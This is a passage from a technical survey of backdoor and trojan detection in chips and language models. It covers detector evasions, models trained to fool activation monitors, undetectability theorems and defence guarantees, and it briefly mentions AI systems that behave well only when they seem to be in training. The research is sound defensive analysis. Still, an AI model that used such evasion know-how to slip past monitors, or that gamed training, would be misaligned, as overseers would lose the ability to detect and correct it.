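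Microsemi replied that it could not confirm or deny the claim because the researchers had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment. According to SecurityWeek, the company also said there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* reports that, according to the company, the chip has an internal test facility that Microsemi disables before shipping. The company said that after a customer programs the chip, only someone with the customer's passcode can enter that facility.

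An early draft of the researchers' paper became public by accident in May 2012, and some news reports said that Chinese manufacturers had inserted the backdoor. On the University of Cambridge's *Research project* page, Skorobogatov denies ever saying this. ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor* reports his view that the chip's own manufacturer put it there.

The two sides therefore seem to disagree more about who can use the chip's undocumented function and what it is for than about whether it exists. Independent engineers could settle who can use it by repeating the experiment. Its purpose is harder to establish, because the same circuitry could be a test facility or a deliberate backdoor. The case shows that measurements can reveal something in a deployed chip that its users didn't know about. It is weaker evidence that measurements can reveal a trojan, since a manufacturer's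 forgotten or hidden test mode is not necessarily malicious.

### Looking for attackers' backdoors in released models

It is less clear whether anyone has found a malicious backdoor in a released language model by inspecting its internals. TrojAI, AuditBench, the UK exercise and the Jane Street contest all used models in which the organisers had planted the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues did detect signs of political censorship in a publicly released Qwen model, but they were looking for it, and the censorship is not a secret trigger that an attacker added. Companies may have reasons not to disclose a real find, so a lack of published cases would be weak evidence of how many exist.

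Reports of malicious files in model repositories can be misleading here. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code packaged with a model from behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights. Ordinary malware scanners look for the malicious code, and finding it does not require understanding the model.

Real backdoors may also be much rarer than the one model in 1,000 assumed in the earlier example of a scanner. If r is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

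r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It will flag 9 backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true share of models that have backdoors.

One person could check all these alarms in about six months at an hour per design, the pace of the 2013 chip contest. The UK blue team, which got most of its answers wrong, spent 32 person-hours per model in the first phase of its audit. At that pace, checking the same alarms would take one person about 16 years.

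For at least half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one clean model in 11,000. Microsoft tested its scanner on 13 clean models, but showing such a low false-alarm rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 33,000 without a false alarm.

If the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, a second detector with the same error rates could cut the list from about 1,000 models to 18, of which 8 would have a backdoor. But a natural trojan, or an odd behavior like model 1's response to "Hello.", might well set off both detectors.

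## Tests against designers who know the detector

In an adaptive test, someone who knows how a detector works designs an implant to evade it. A benchmark cannot replace this test, because nobody designed its implants with the detector in mind. One scheme in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) keeps near-copies of the test circuits out of the training data. This gives a fairer Trust-Hub score, but only for trojans whose designers were not trying to evade the detector. Haider, Jin and colleagues (2014) similarly argue in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* that a low miss rate on a small, fixed set of public trojans is weak assurance, because later trojans have repeatedly got past the countermeasures.

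In an adaptive test, one successful evasion refutes the claim that a detector catches every implant of a given kind, but a failed attempt shows only that those attackers did not evade it in the time they had. In the 2013 contest, FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor that the competing teams had built, and the next year another team evaded it.

### Evasions in chips, 2011 to 2014

Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), introduced in 2010, assumes that malicious logic contains a pair of signals that stay equal throughout testing. *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) showed that malicious logic can be built without such a pair. Two of the paper's four authors, Hicks and King, had helped create UCI.

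VeriTrust and FANCI followed in 2013, and both detected every Trust-Hub trojan they were tested on. In 2014, *DeTrust*, by Zhang, Yuan and Xu, who had all worked on VeriTrust, presented trojans that evaded both detectors. Each detector examines a limited part of a circuit at a time and relies on signs of a trojan being visible within that part. The proof behind VeriTrust still holds, but it applies to a formula that contains the whole trigger, while the tool checks a circuit piece by piece.

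Methods that inspect the finished chip had similar trouble. In 2013, Becker and colleagues presented a trojan below the gate level. They claim in their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018), that the trojan resists detailed optical inspection and comparison with a golden chip because the wiring looks legitimate. Power fingerprinting relies on even an inactive trojan affecting a chip's power use, and in 2014 Jin and Sullivan showed that it can miss a trojan masked while dormant. They simulated 200 clean and 200 infected chips, then measured 18 manufactured chips of each kind. In both experiments, the power readings of the two groups overlapped, although the trojan was well above the size that earlier methods had detected.

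Checks based on formal logic have weaknesses too. Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, note that researchers had bypassed UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI, and then examine newer tools. A commercial verification tool found a Trust-Hub trojan but missed a modified version because it can check only a limited number of clock cycles. Another method tracks a secret key through the circuit and raises an alarm if the key reaches an output where it does not belong. It is designed to allow the key to reach the encrypted output, so it cannot detect a leak there. Nahiyan and colleagues report that their own method avoids these problems, but they validated it on 18 Trust-Hub circuits.

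Machine-learning detectors rely on new trojans resembling old ones. *TrojanGYM* (2026) found that these detectors did much worse when researchers tuned trojans to evade them.

Claims that a trojan evades detection can also be wrong. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) found that an electron microscope can reveal the kind of change Becker and colleagues had made below the gate level. They tested this on a specially made chip that used the same principle, not on the original trojan. The inspection requires up to 16 times as many images as inspecting a metal layer.

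Another dispute concerns HaTCh, a detector that Haider's group proposed in 2014. Bhardwaj and colleagues later reported a trojan that evaded it. Haider, Jin and van Dijk replied in *Comments on “Defeating HaTCh”* (2018) that the claim was incorrect. They were defending their own detector, so an independent test would be more convincing than either paper.

### How the defenders replied

The obvious repair for VeriTrust and FANCI was to examine larger parts of the circuit at once. Zhang and colleagues describe extended versions that would catch their trojans, but the cost rises so quickly that they consider them impractical for large circuits. In lecture slides, van Dijk, Haider and colleagues (2017), in *HaTCh*, estimate how the cost grows with m, the number of inputs to the trojan:

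- Extended VeriTrust grows as 2^m.
- Extended FANCI grows as m·2^m.
- HaTCh grows as (2n²)^d, where n is the number of wires and d is the number of wires that together carry the trigger signal.

For the trojans in Trust-Hub, d is 1, so the computation HaTCh needs grows only with the square of the number of wires. In the slides' harder example, d rises slowly with m. At 256 inputs, the formulas give about 10^77 for extended VeriTrust and between 10^27 and 10^51 for HaTCh, depending on the type of gate. These figures omit constant factors, so they are not running times, but even the smallest is far too large to be practical. At 32 inputs, HaTCh's formula gives a larger number than either of the other two, so it has an advantage only for wide triggers.

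HaTCh runs ordinary tests on a design and lists the wires, or combinations of wires, that the tests never activated. It then adds logic to the chip that raises an alarm if any of them becomes active in use. In one Trust-Hub circuit, 100 test patterns cut the list from 5,860 wires to one. In another, 1,215 wires remained after 200,000 patterns. Nobody has to work out what those wires do, but each needs monitoring, and a harmless one could later set off a false alarm. Van Dijk and colleagues report that HaTCh caught every trojan they tried, including those that had evaded VeriTrust and FANCI. But those trojans were built to evade other detectors, so this was not an adaptive test of HaTCh.

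A run-time monitor that checks only the logic a detector has flagged cannot catch a trojan in the rest of the design. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BlueChip, the system that Hicks and colleagues built around UCI, cannot stop a trojan that UCI misses, because it replaces only the logic that UCI flags.

Jin and Sullivan avoid the list by monitoring the power use of the whole chip. A sensor on the chip compares the current with upper and lower limits that engineers set from measurements of that same chip, so manufacturing differences between chips don't matter. In simulation, the monitor could catch a trojan that stayed active for more than two clock cycles. Of the 18 infected chips they had made, 16 showed a measurable change in power when the trojan turned on, so the monitor would probably have missed the other two. It also can't detect a trojan before it turns on, and a corrupt foundry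 could tamper with the sensor because it makes the whole chip.

Waksman and colleagues recommended combining static analysis with validation testing. Testers who assume that FANCI will catch the rare triggers can concentrate on the reset, the clock and other signals they might otherwise neglect. This works only if one method catches what the other misses, and the 2014 evasion got past both.

Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that an analyst identify the most sensitive parts of a design, such as the encryption unit, trace which circuitry can influence them, and run the computationally intensive detectors only there. This seems sensible for a chip whose important parts are obvious, but they acknowledge that how to choose those parts in general was still an open question.

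### Models trained with a monitor in view

Most activation-based detectors assume that a triggered input leaves an unusual pattern inside the model. In tests from 2025 and 2026, training sometimes weakened this pattern.

In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) tested five backdoored models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model to process triggered inputs more like normal ones, and no single detector remained accurate in every test. Their defence, SafetyNet, combines four detectors and raises an alarm if any of them does. On models with a fixed-word trigger, the training reduced SafetyNet's average accuracy from 98.9% to 89.8%. Most of the drop came from Llama-3, where accuracy fell from 100% to 69.1%. Accuracy on Qwen hardly changed.

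Hiding a backdoor from one detector sometimes made it easier for another to find. One of SafetyNet's four detectors improved from 33.6% to 100% on Llama-3 after training meant to hide the backdoor. This is a good reason to use several detectors, but the simulated attacker did not know which ones SafetyNet contained. Chaudhary and Barez also ran a test aimed at one of the four. Neither experiment shows how SafetyNet would perform against an attacker who trained against all four at once.

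Two 2026 studies trained models to evade probes and got different results. In *What the Model Cannot See*, training against probes on the final layer defeated those probes but made the models detectable by a different measurement. The paper does not claim that this trade-off will always hold. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* studied backdoors in models that reason in activations instead of written words, and two attempts to hide the backdoors failed. A probe still separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly, even after the researchers had trained a model against it. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a defender who does not know the trigger would not have.

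Researchers have tested other defences only against attackers who were unaware of them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on a model trained to evade detectors that read activations, and the method still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. This shows that functional attribution does not share those detectors' weakness, but the test did not include a model trained to evade functional attribution itself.

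They argue that evading functional attribution might be difficult. A backdoor that relied on the weights behind a model's normal answers would probably damage normal performance, so a stealthy one should rely mainly on other weights, and functional attribution looks for that difference. This seems plausible, but the backdoors in Gaperon shared some attention heads with ordinary language processing, so the separation may not be clean, and an adaptive test would give better evidence than this argument.

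Mahmoud and colleagues, who looked for features that several backdoors share, likewise assume an attacker who wants to pass standard evaluation but does not try to avoid the shared features. Anthropic's probes were not tested against deliberate evasion either, because Hubinger's team had made the sleeper agents for an earlier study.

### Why the detectors failed

These detectors measure properties that tend to accompany an implant when the attacker isn't thinking about the detector, rather than malice itself. FANCI measures how rarely one signal affects another, VeriTrust measures redundancy during tests, and fingerprints and activation monitors measure deviation from normal. Once attackers know which property a detector measures, they can try to change that property, which they have no reason to preserve, and keep the payload.

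A defender can respond by raising the cut-off, but this flags more innocent parts. In the small circuit used earlier to explain control values, the four values average 0.3125. Zhang and colleagues note that FANCI, when it uses the average, flags this circuit only if the cut-off is higher than that. But each input of an ordinary three-input AND gate has a control value of 0.25, and the values fall further as inputs are added. A cut-off high enough to catch the trojan would therefore also flag every AND gate with three or more inputs.

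Extending the detectors has a similar effect. When FANCI examines a larger part of the circuit, even legitimate inputs have little influence on a distant output. When VeriTrust does so, the tests cover a smaller share of the possible cases, and more inputs look redundant. An attacker may therefore only need to make a trojan resemble so much normal logic that nobody has time to check everything the detectors flag.

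SafetyNet shows the same problem in models. For the fixed-word backdoors, it flagged inputs that scored more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. For a code backdoor like the one in Hubinger's models, Chaudhary and Barez lowered the threshold to half a standard deviation. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, each detector will then flag about 31% of harmless inputs, and SafetyNet flags an input if any one detector does. Accuracy was between 79% and 86%, even though the AUROC was 100%. An AUROC of 100% means that some threshold would have separated harmless from triggered inputs without error, but a defender needs triggered examples to find it.

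Attackers can also run a public detector before they deliver a chip or model, and revise the implant until it passes. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is easier with FANCI than with UCI or VeriTrust, because the attacker does not have to guess what tests the defender will run. With models, training can optimise against a monitor's output, so the attacker may not have to revise the implant by hand.

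FANCI's random sampling gives some protection against attackers who know the detector, because they can't predict exactly what scores the buyer will see. But with 10,000 samples, the estimate for a wire whose true control value is 0.25 will usually be within 0.01 of that value. Such small variation could expose only a trojan that barely passes the attacker's own check.

Keeping part of the detector secret, or creating it after delivery, may work better. Attackers who understand Jin and Sullivan's power monitor still do not know its limits, which engineers measure for each chip after manufacture and store elsewhere. When Chaudhary and Barez trained a new copy of one detector on the models that had learned to evade the original, it worked nearly as well as the original had on the first backdoored models. Neither precaution helps if the property the detector measures is gone.

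### How much control the attacker has

These evasions assume attackers with a lot of control. Nahiyan and colleagues observe that the vendor of a design block has full control over it, so the vendor can redesign any part to suit the trojan. A rogue engineer at a foundry starts with somebody else's finished layout and has less freedom. Attackers on language models differ at least as much:

| Attacker | What they control | Can they check the finished model before the defender gets it? |
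|---|---|---|
| Someone who publishes poisoned text | Some of the training examples | No |
| A contractor who fine-tunes the model | The examples and what the training rewards | Yes |
| Someone who edits the weights and redistributes the model | Any weight in the finished model | Yes |

An attacker needs control over the training objective to use the adaptive training that weakened activation monitors, and someone who only publishes poisoned text doesn't have that control. A monitor that fails against a malicious contractor could therefore still be useful against poisoned web pages, which is a reason to test the two cases separately. The monitor could also fail against poisoned web pages, since a poisoned model might happen to represent its backdoor in a way the monitor misses.

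Good results against a weak attacker are an even poorer guide to results against a strong one. The shared features found by Mahmoud and colleagues mattered less for a backdoor written directly into the weights, even though its maker was not trying to avoid them. A company that trains its own model on public text mainly has to worry about the first attacker, but one that downloads a finished model from a stranger has to consider all three.

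## Proofs: what can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Knowing how a detector works does not help an attacker if the defender has a proof that covers every possible implant. In hardware, the strongest such proof shows that two circuits are equivalent. Given a trusted specification, software can in principle prove that a design produces the specified output for every input. Any trojan that changes an output makes the proof fail, however rare its trigger.

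### Checking a circuit against its specification

Take the simplest kind of trojan, an AND gate that feeds an XOR gate on an output line. If the AND gate's inputs are a and b and the specification says that the output equals x, the suspect circuit computes x XOR (a·b) instead. An equivalence checker joins the two outputs with another XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when the two versions disagree:

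difference = x XOR (x XOR a·b) = a·b.

It then uses a solver to check whether any input makes the difference equal to 1. The solver finds one, a = b = 1, which is the trigger. Without the trojan, the difference would be x XOR x, which is always 0, so the solver would have proved the circuit correct for every input. A 64-wire trigger would be no harder to find here. Random tests would almost never hit it, but the solver can derive it from the formula, because an AND of 64 wires is 1 only when all of them are 1.

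Larger circuits are harder because no known method solves every such formula quickly, and in the worst case the time can roughly double with each extra input. Engineers still routinely use equivalence checking to confirm that design software has translated a design correctly. In that case the two versions have matching storage elements and similar logic, so the checker can compare them piece by piece. A vendor's processor and an independently written specification may have neither, so this approach may not work for them.

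Memory makes the problem worse, since a circuit with n storage elements can be in up to 2^n states. Checkers often copy the logic once per clock tick and examine a fixed number of ticks. Checking 1,000 ticks turns a design of 10,000 gates into one of 10 million, and cannot rule out a time bomb that goes off after 2^40 ticks.

The trusted specification is often missing, because the datasheet that comes with a bought-in block is usually too vague to prove anything against. Even a precise specification can have gaps. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes trojans hidden in behaviour that the specification leaves open, such as the response to an input that nobody is supposed to send. The altered design still meets the specification, so a proof that it does would succeed.

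### Proving one security property

A buyer who can't fully specify a chip may still be able to specify something it must not do. For example, an encryption chip should use its key to produce the ciphertext (the encrypted output) and should not send the key anywhere else. Information-flow verification checks whether a secret can reach a place where it does not belong, regardless of whether the parts along the way look odd or are rarely active.

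The check has to test whether a secret bit influences an output, not whether their values can match. Nahiyan and colleagues tried a rule from earlier work that raised an alarm if an output could equal a secret bit or its opposite. In a small benchmark circuit, the rule raised an alarm about an input and an output with no path between them, because the checker could set the other inputs so that the two values matched.

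Nahiyan and colleagues' own method borrows a tool that manufacturers use to find defective chips. The tool looks for inputs that would reveal a defect, such as a wire stuck at 0, somewhere in the circuit. The method tests the wire carrying a key bit as if it might be stuck. If the tool can reveal both a stuck-at-0 and a stuck-at-1 defect at some point in the circuit, the key bit must influence that point. The method follows the bit this way from one layer of storage elements to the next.

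The method then has to separate leaks from legitimate flows. If the key reaches a storage element that does not feed the ciphertext, the method flags that element. A trojan can also leak the key through the ciphertext output, but that path is usually much shorter than the path through the encryption. The inputs that expose a leak often reveal the trigger too.

The method detected all 18 trojans in the team's tests. Twelve leaked a secret, and six let an unauthorised part of the circuit change protected data, such as a processor's current instruction. Four of the twelve were always-active trojans, which FANCI leaves to ordinary testing. In one encryption circuit, a key bit could reach 42 points, 16 of which belonged to the trojan. Tracing one key bit took between 1.5 seconds and about six minutes.

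However, the team had chosen trojans that violate information-flow rules, and eight of the twelve leaks used the same payload. The tests included no clean designs, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate.

The method can prove that a leak exists by finding an input that demonstrates it. A search that finds nothing does not rule out a leak, because the search may run out of time deep inside a circuit and the tool cannot handle some types of storage element. Nahiyan and colleagues argue that an attacker would gain little from a leak that deep, which is plausible but not a proof. The method also does not cover trojans added at the foundry.

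Even a complete proof covers only the property someone stated. Nahiyan and colleagues used a commercial tool to check whether a key bit could reach any output port in two circuits with trojans. The tool found no leak, because these trojans revealed the key through the power use of an internal register. Its answer may well have been correct for the property it checked, but that property didn't cover leaks through power use. Hu and colleagues add that engineers usually write these properties by hand, and that information-flow checks are weaker against trojans that simply disable a device.

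### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some of the best-known theorems about models concern what defenders cannot do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. An honest company runs the agreed training procedure and delivers a model h. A malicious one delivers a model h′ and keeps a secret key, which lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

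|Pr[D flags h′] − Pr[D flags h]| is negligible.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. Every efficient test flags backdoored and honest models at rates that differ by only a negligible amount.

In black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while in white-box undetectability it receives a complete description of the model, including every weight. An interpretability tool that reliably detected a white-box undetectable backdoor would also break the cryptography that the proof relies on.

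Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors exist for any classifier when the detector has only black-box access, and for two kinds of simple network even when it has white-box access. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that certain deep networks can be backdoored so that even a detector with all the weights and unlimited computing time can hardly distinguish them from honestly trained ones.

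These theorems rule out a detector that works on every model, but they do not show that the backdoors attackers usually plant are undetectable. The 2026 theorem covers networks with a random first layer that training never changes, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs. Text can meet the last condition, but developers normally train a language model's first layer along with the rest. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets its owner find pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. This effect differs greatly from writing insecure code when the prompt mentions a certain year.

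How well the backdoor is hidden also depends on how much the network's first layer compresses its input. If the layer compresses n numbers into m, the statistical distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a network that compresses 784 numbers into 256, for which √(m/n) is 0.57. At that distance, the best possible detector could be right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They leave the exact distance for such networks to future work.

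An earlier theorem covers some language models. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Such obfuscation is currently far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem also requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models do not.

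The 2022 paper suggests partial remedies. A company could prove cryptographically that it followed the customer's training instructions, including how it chose its random numbers. This does not help a customer who pays the company to decide how to train the model. The customer could also average the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of each input, which cancels the effect of small alterations to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that uses larger alterations.

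### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Since it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. They define the problem as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
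2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on other inputs. A class of functions is defendable if some defender strategy wins this game with high probability against every attacker.

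The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make an ordinary function and a backdoored one look the same. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an original function that returns 1 at x* and a backdoored one that returns 1 somewhere else. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would see an ordinary member of the class and an input on which it almost certainly returns 0, and could only guess which case it was.

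With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If d is the VC dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To do this, the defender trains a new predictor on random inputs labelled by the suspect function and compares the two answers on the input in question. The random inputs rarely include any that the attacker changed, so the predictor usually learns the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If d is 1,000 and the attacker changed one input in a million, each predictor can use about 200,000 samples with at most a 20% chance of including a changed one.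 The defender then wins about 98.5% of the time. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a clean language model to imitate a suspect one on ordinary prompts, uses a similar idea but lacks the guarantee.

This guarantee's requirements are much harder to meet for a large language model, because a network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. With 8 billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion, and the defender would need far more than 8 billion samples.

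The predictor in the general proof takes exponential time, so whether an efficient defence exists is a separate question. Christiano and colleagues show that one does exist for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The converse is false, because they also construct a somewhat artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, because that class includes obfuscated circuits.

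### Why decision trees are easier

A decision tree tests an input's bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, each test halves the share of inputs on that path, so a leaf at depth k receives one input in 2^k.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. Together, the two paths fix at most a + b bits, so at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs follow both. The trees disagree on every one of those inputs, and the attacker may change only a fraction ε, so

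2^−(a+b) ≤ ε, which means a + b ≥ log₂(1/ε).

If ε is 2^−60, at least one of the two depths must be 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so the trigger almost certainly reached a shallower leaf there, and the deep leaf must be in the backdoored tree. The defender only has to run the suspect tree once on an input and flag the input if it ends at depth 30 or more. This test doesn't require learning anything from samples.

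FANCI also looks for rarity but offers no guarantee, whereas the depth of a leaf measures rarity exactly. Christiano and colleagues call a defence based on leaf depth mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They show why this is harder for other functions with two logical formulas that differ on a single input. In the backdoored formula, every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate looks rarely used when examined alone. Trojans evaded FANCI and VeriTrust in a similar way. An equivalent version of the formula contains a rarely active part, so a defender might have to rewrite a function before inspecting it.

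Language models have no obvious equivalent of a leaf's depth, and prompts are far from uniformly random bits. Real attackers also choose their triggers rather than drawing them at random. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to behave well only when it seems to be in training, and they acknowledge that this case has no random trigger either. A defence that trains a new model could reproduce the problem, because a similar training process created it. The researchers consider mechanistic defences more promising in this case, but have few examples of them.

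### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove backdoors without detecting them, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The approach builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can choose a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the majority answer over many choices of u is almost certainly right.

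The same idea can defeat a backdoor because the defender does not use the model's answer to the suspicious input, which the attacker may have changed. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, at least approximately. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. If the points are 2 and 4 units away and the model answers 11 and 15, the answer rises by 2 per unit, so the answer at the suspicious input should be 7. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

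This differs from averaging over noisy copies of the suspicious input, which all lie close to it. An attacker could corrupt the model's outputs on every input in that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

However, the method amplifies small errors. With n input variables, the basic guarantee requires the model to be about 20n times more accurate on most inputs than the defender wants the final answer to be. For 100 variables, the factor is 2,000. The method also works for polynomials of degree k, but the errors can then grow by roughly (n·k²)^k. For 100 variables and degree 3, this is about 700 million, before counting constant factors.

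A second method produces a whole clean model. It applies when the correct answers depend mainly on a modest number of strong patterns in the input bits, as in shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength from trusted data. The resulting model is practically independent of anything the attacker chose.

In the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs, and the trigger is random. In the setting studied by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker chooses the input but not the distribution or the correct answers. Their guarantee doesn't require access to the model's weights or any assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. It does require that the model be accurate on average, which the defender can test, and that the correct answers have a particular mathematical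 structure, which the defender generally has to assume.

That assumption is the main obstacle for language models. Nobody knows how to work out the right response to a request for a login function from the model's responses to random other prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on practical models.

### Backdoors installed through poisoned data

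A later theorem, from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), favours the defender in a different setting, where attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. These labels tell the model which inputs should set off the backdoor. If training can learn the trigger rule from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker also cannot install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it.

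Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sets of models did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

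The theorem does not help a defender discover that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. This assumption matters less for a fixed phrase, which one or two examples may reveal, than for a trigger such as a writing style. Kaneko also tried obtaining the examples with a trigger-reconstruction method. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. When it required ten strings to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 samples. The reconstruction method also used the backdoor's known reply, which a real auditor might not have.

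The result does not contradict the undetectability theorems, because those theorems assume attackers with more control over training or over the finished model. The result excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs, so it does not cover everything someone could publish on the web.

### What a guarantee needs

Guarantees in both fields depend on a specification, a defined class of implants, a bound on the attacker's power and enough computing time:

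| Condition | In chips | In the theory of models | In an ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A trusted netlist, or a rule about where a key may go | An original function, or correct answers with a known structure | No complete one |
| Class of implants | Any change to an output, or any forbidden flow | Any change that affects at most a fraction ε of inputs | Possible to define for narrow cases, but triggers can be common and payloads subtle |
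| Bound on the attacker | No tampering at the foundry | A random trigger, or influence only through labels | Depends on who trained and handled the model |
| Computing time | Often enough for a small block, rarely for a whole chip | Enough for decision trees and some other simple classes | No known efficient method |

Even a partial specification, like the rule for encryption keys, is hard to apply to a language model. An information-flow check is useful on a chip because many parts should have no influence on one another. In a model, attention lets almost any token affect everything that follows, so the check would nearly always show that a given part of the prompt can influence the output.

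An auditor could state a narrower rule, for example that no five-token phrase may make the model give the same fixed reply to unrelated questions. This rule would supply a partial specification and a class of implants, but the auditor would still lack the computing time to check it. There are far too many such phrases to try, and a proof that avoided trying them all would have to account for billions of continuous weights at once.

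The assumption developers can control most is the limit on what an attacker can do. A company that trains its own model can exclude the attackers in the undetectability theorems by securing the code, the random numbers and the finished weights, but these measures do not exclude attackers who poison its data.
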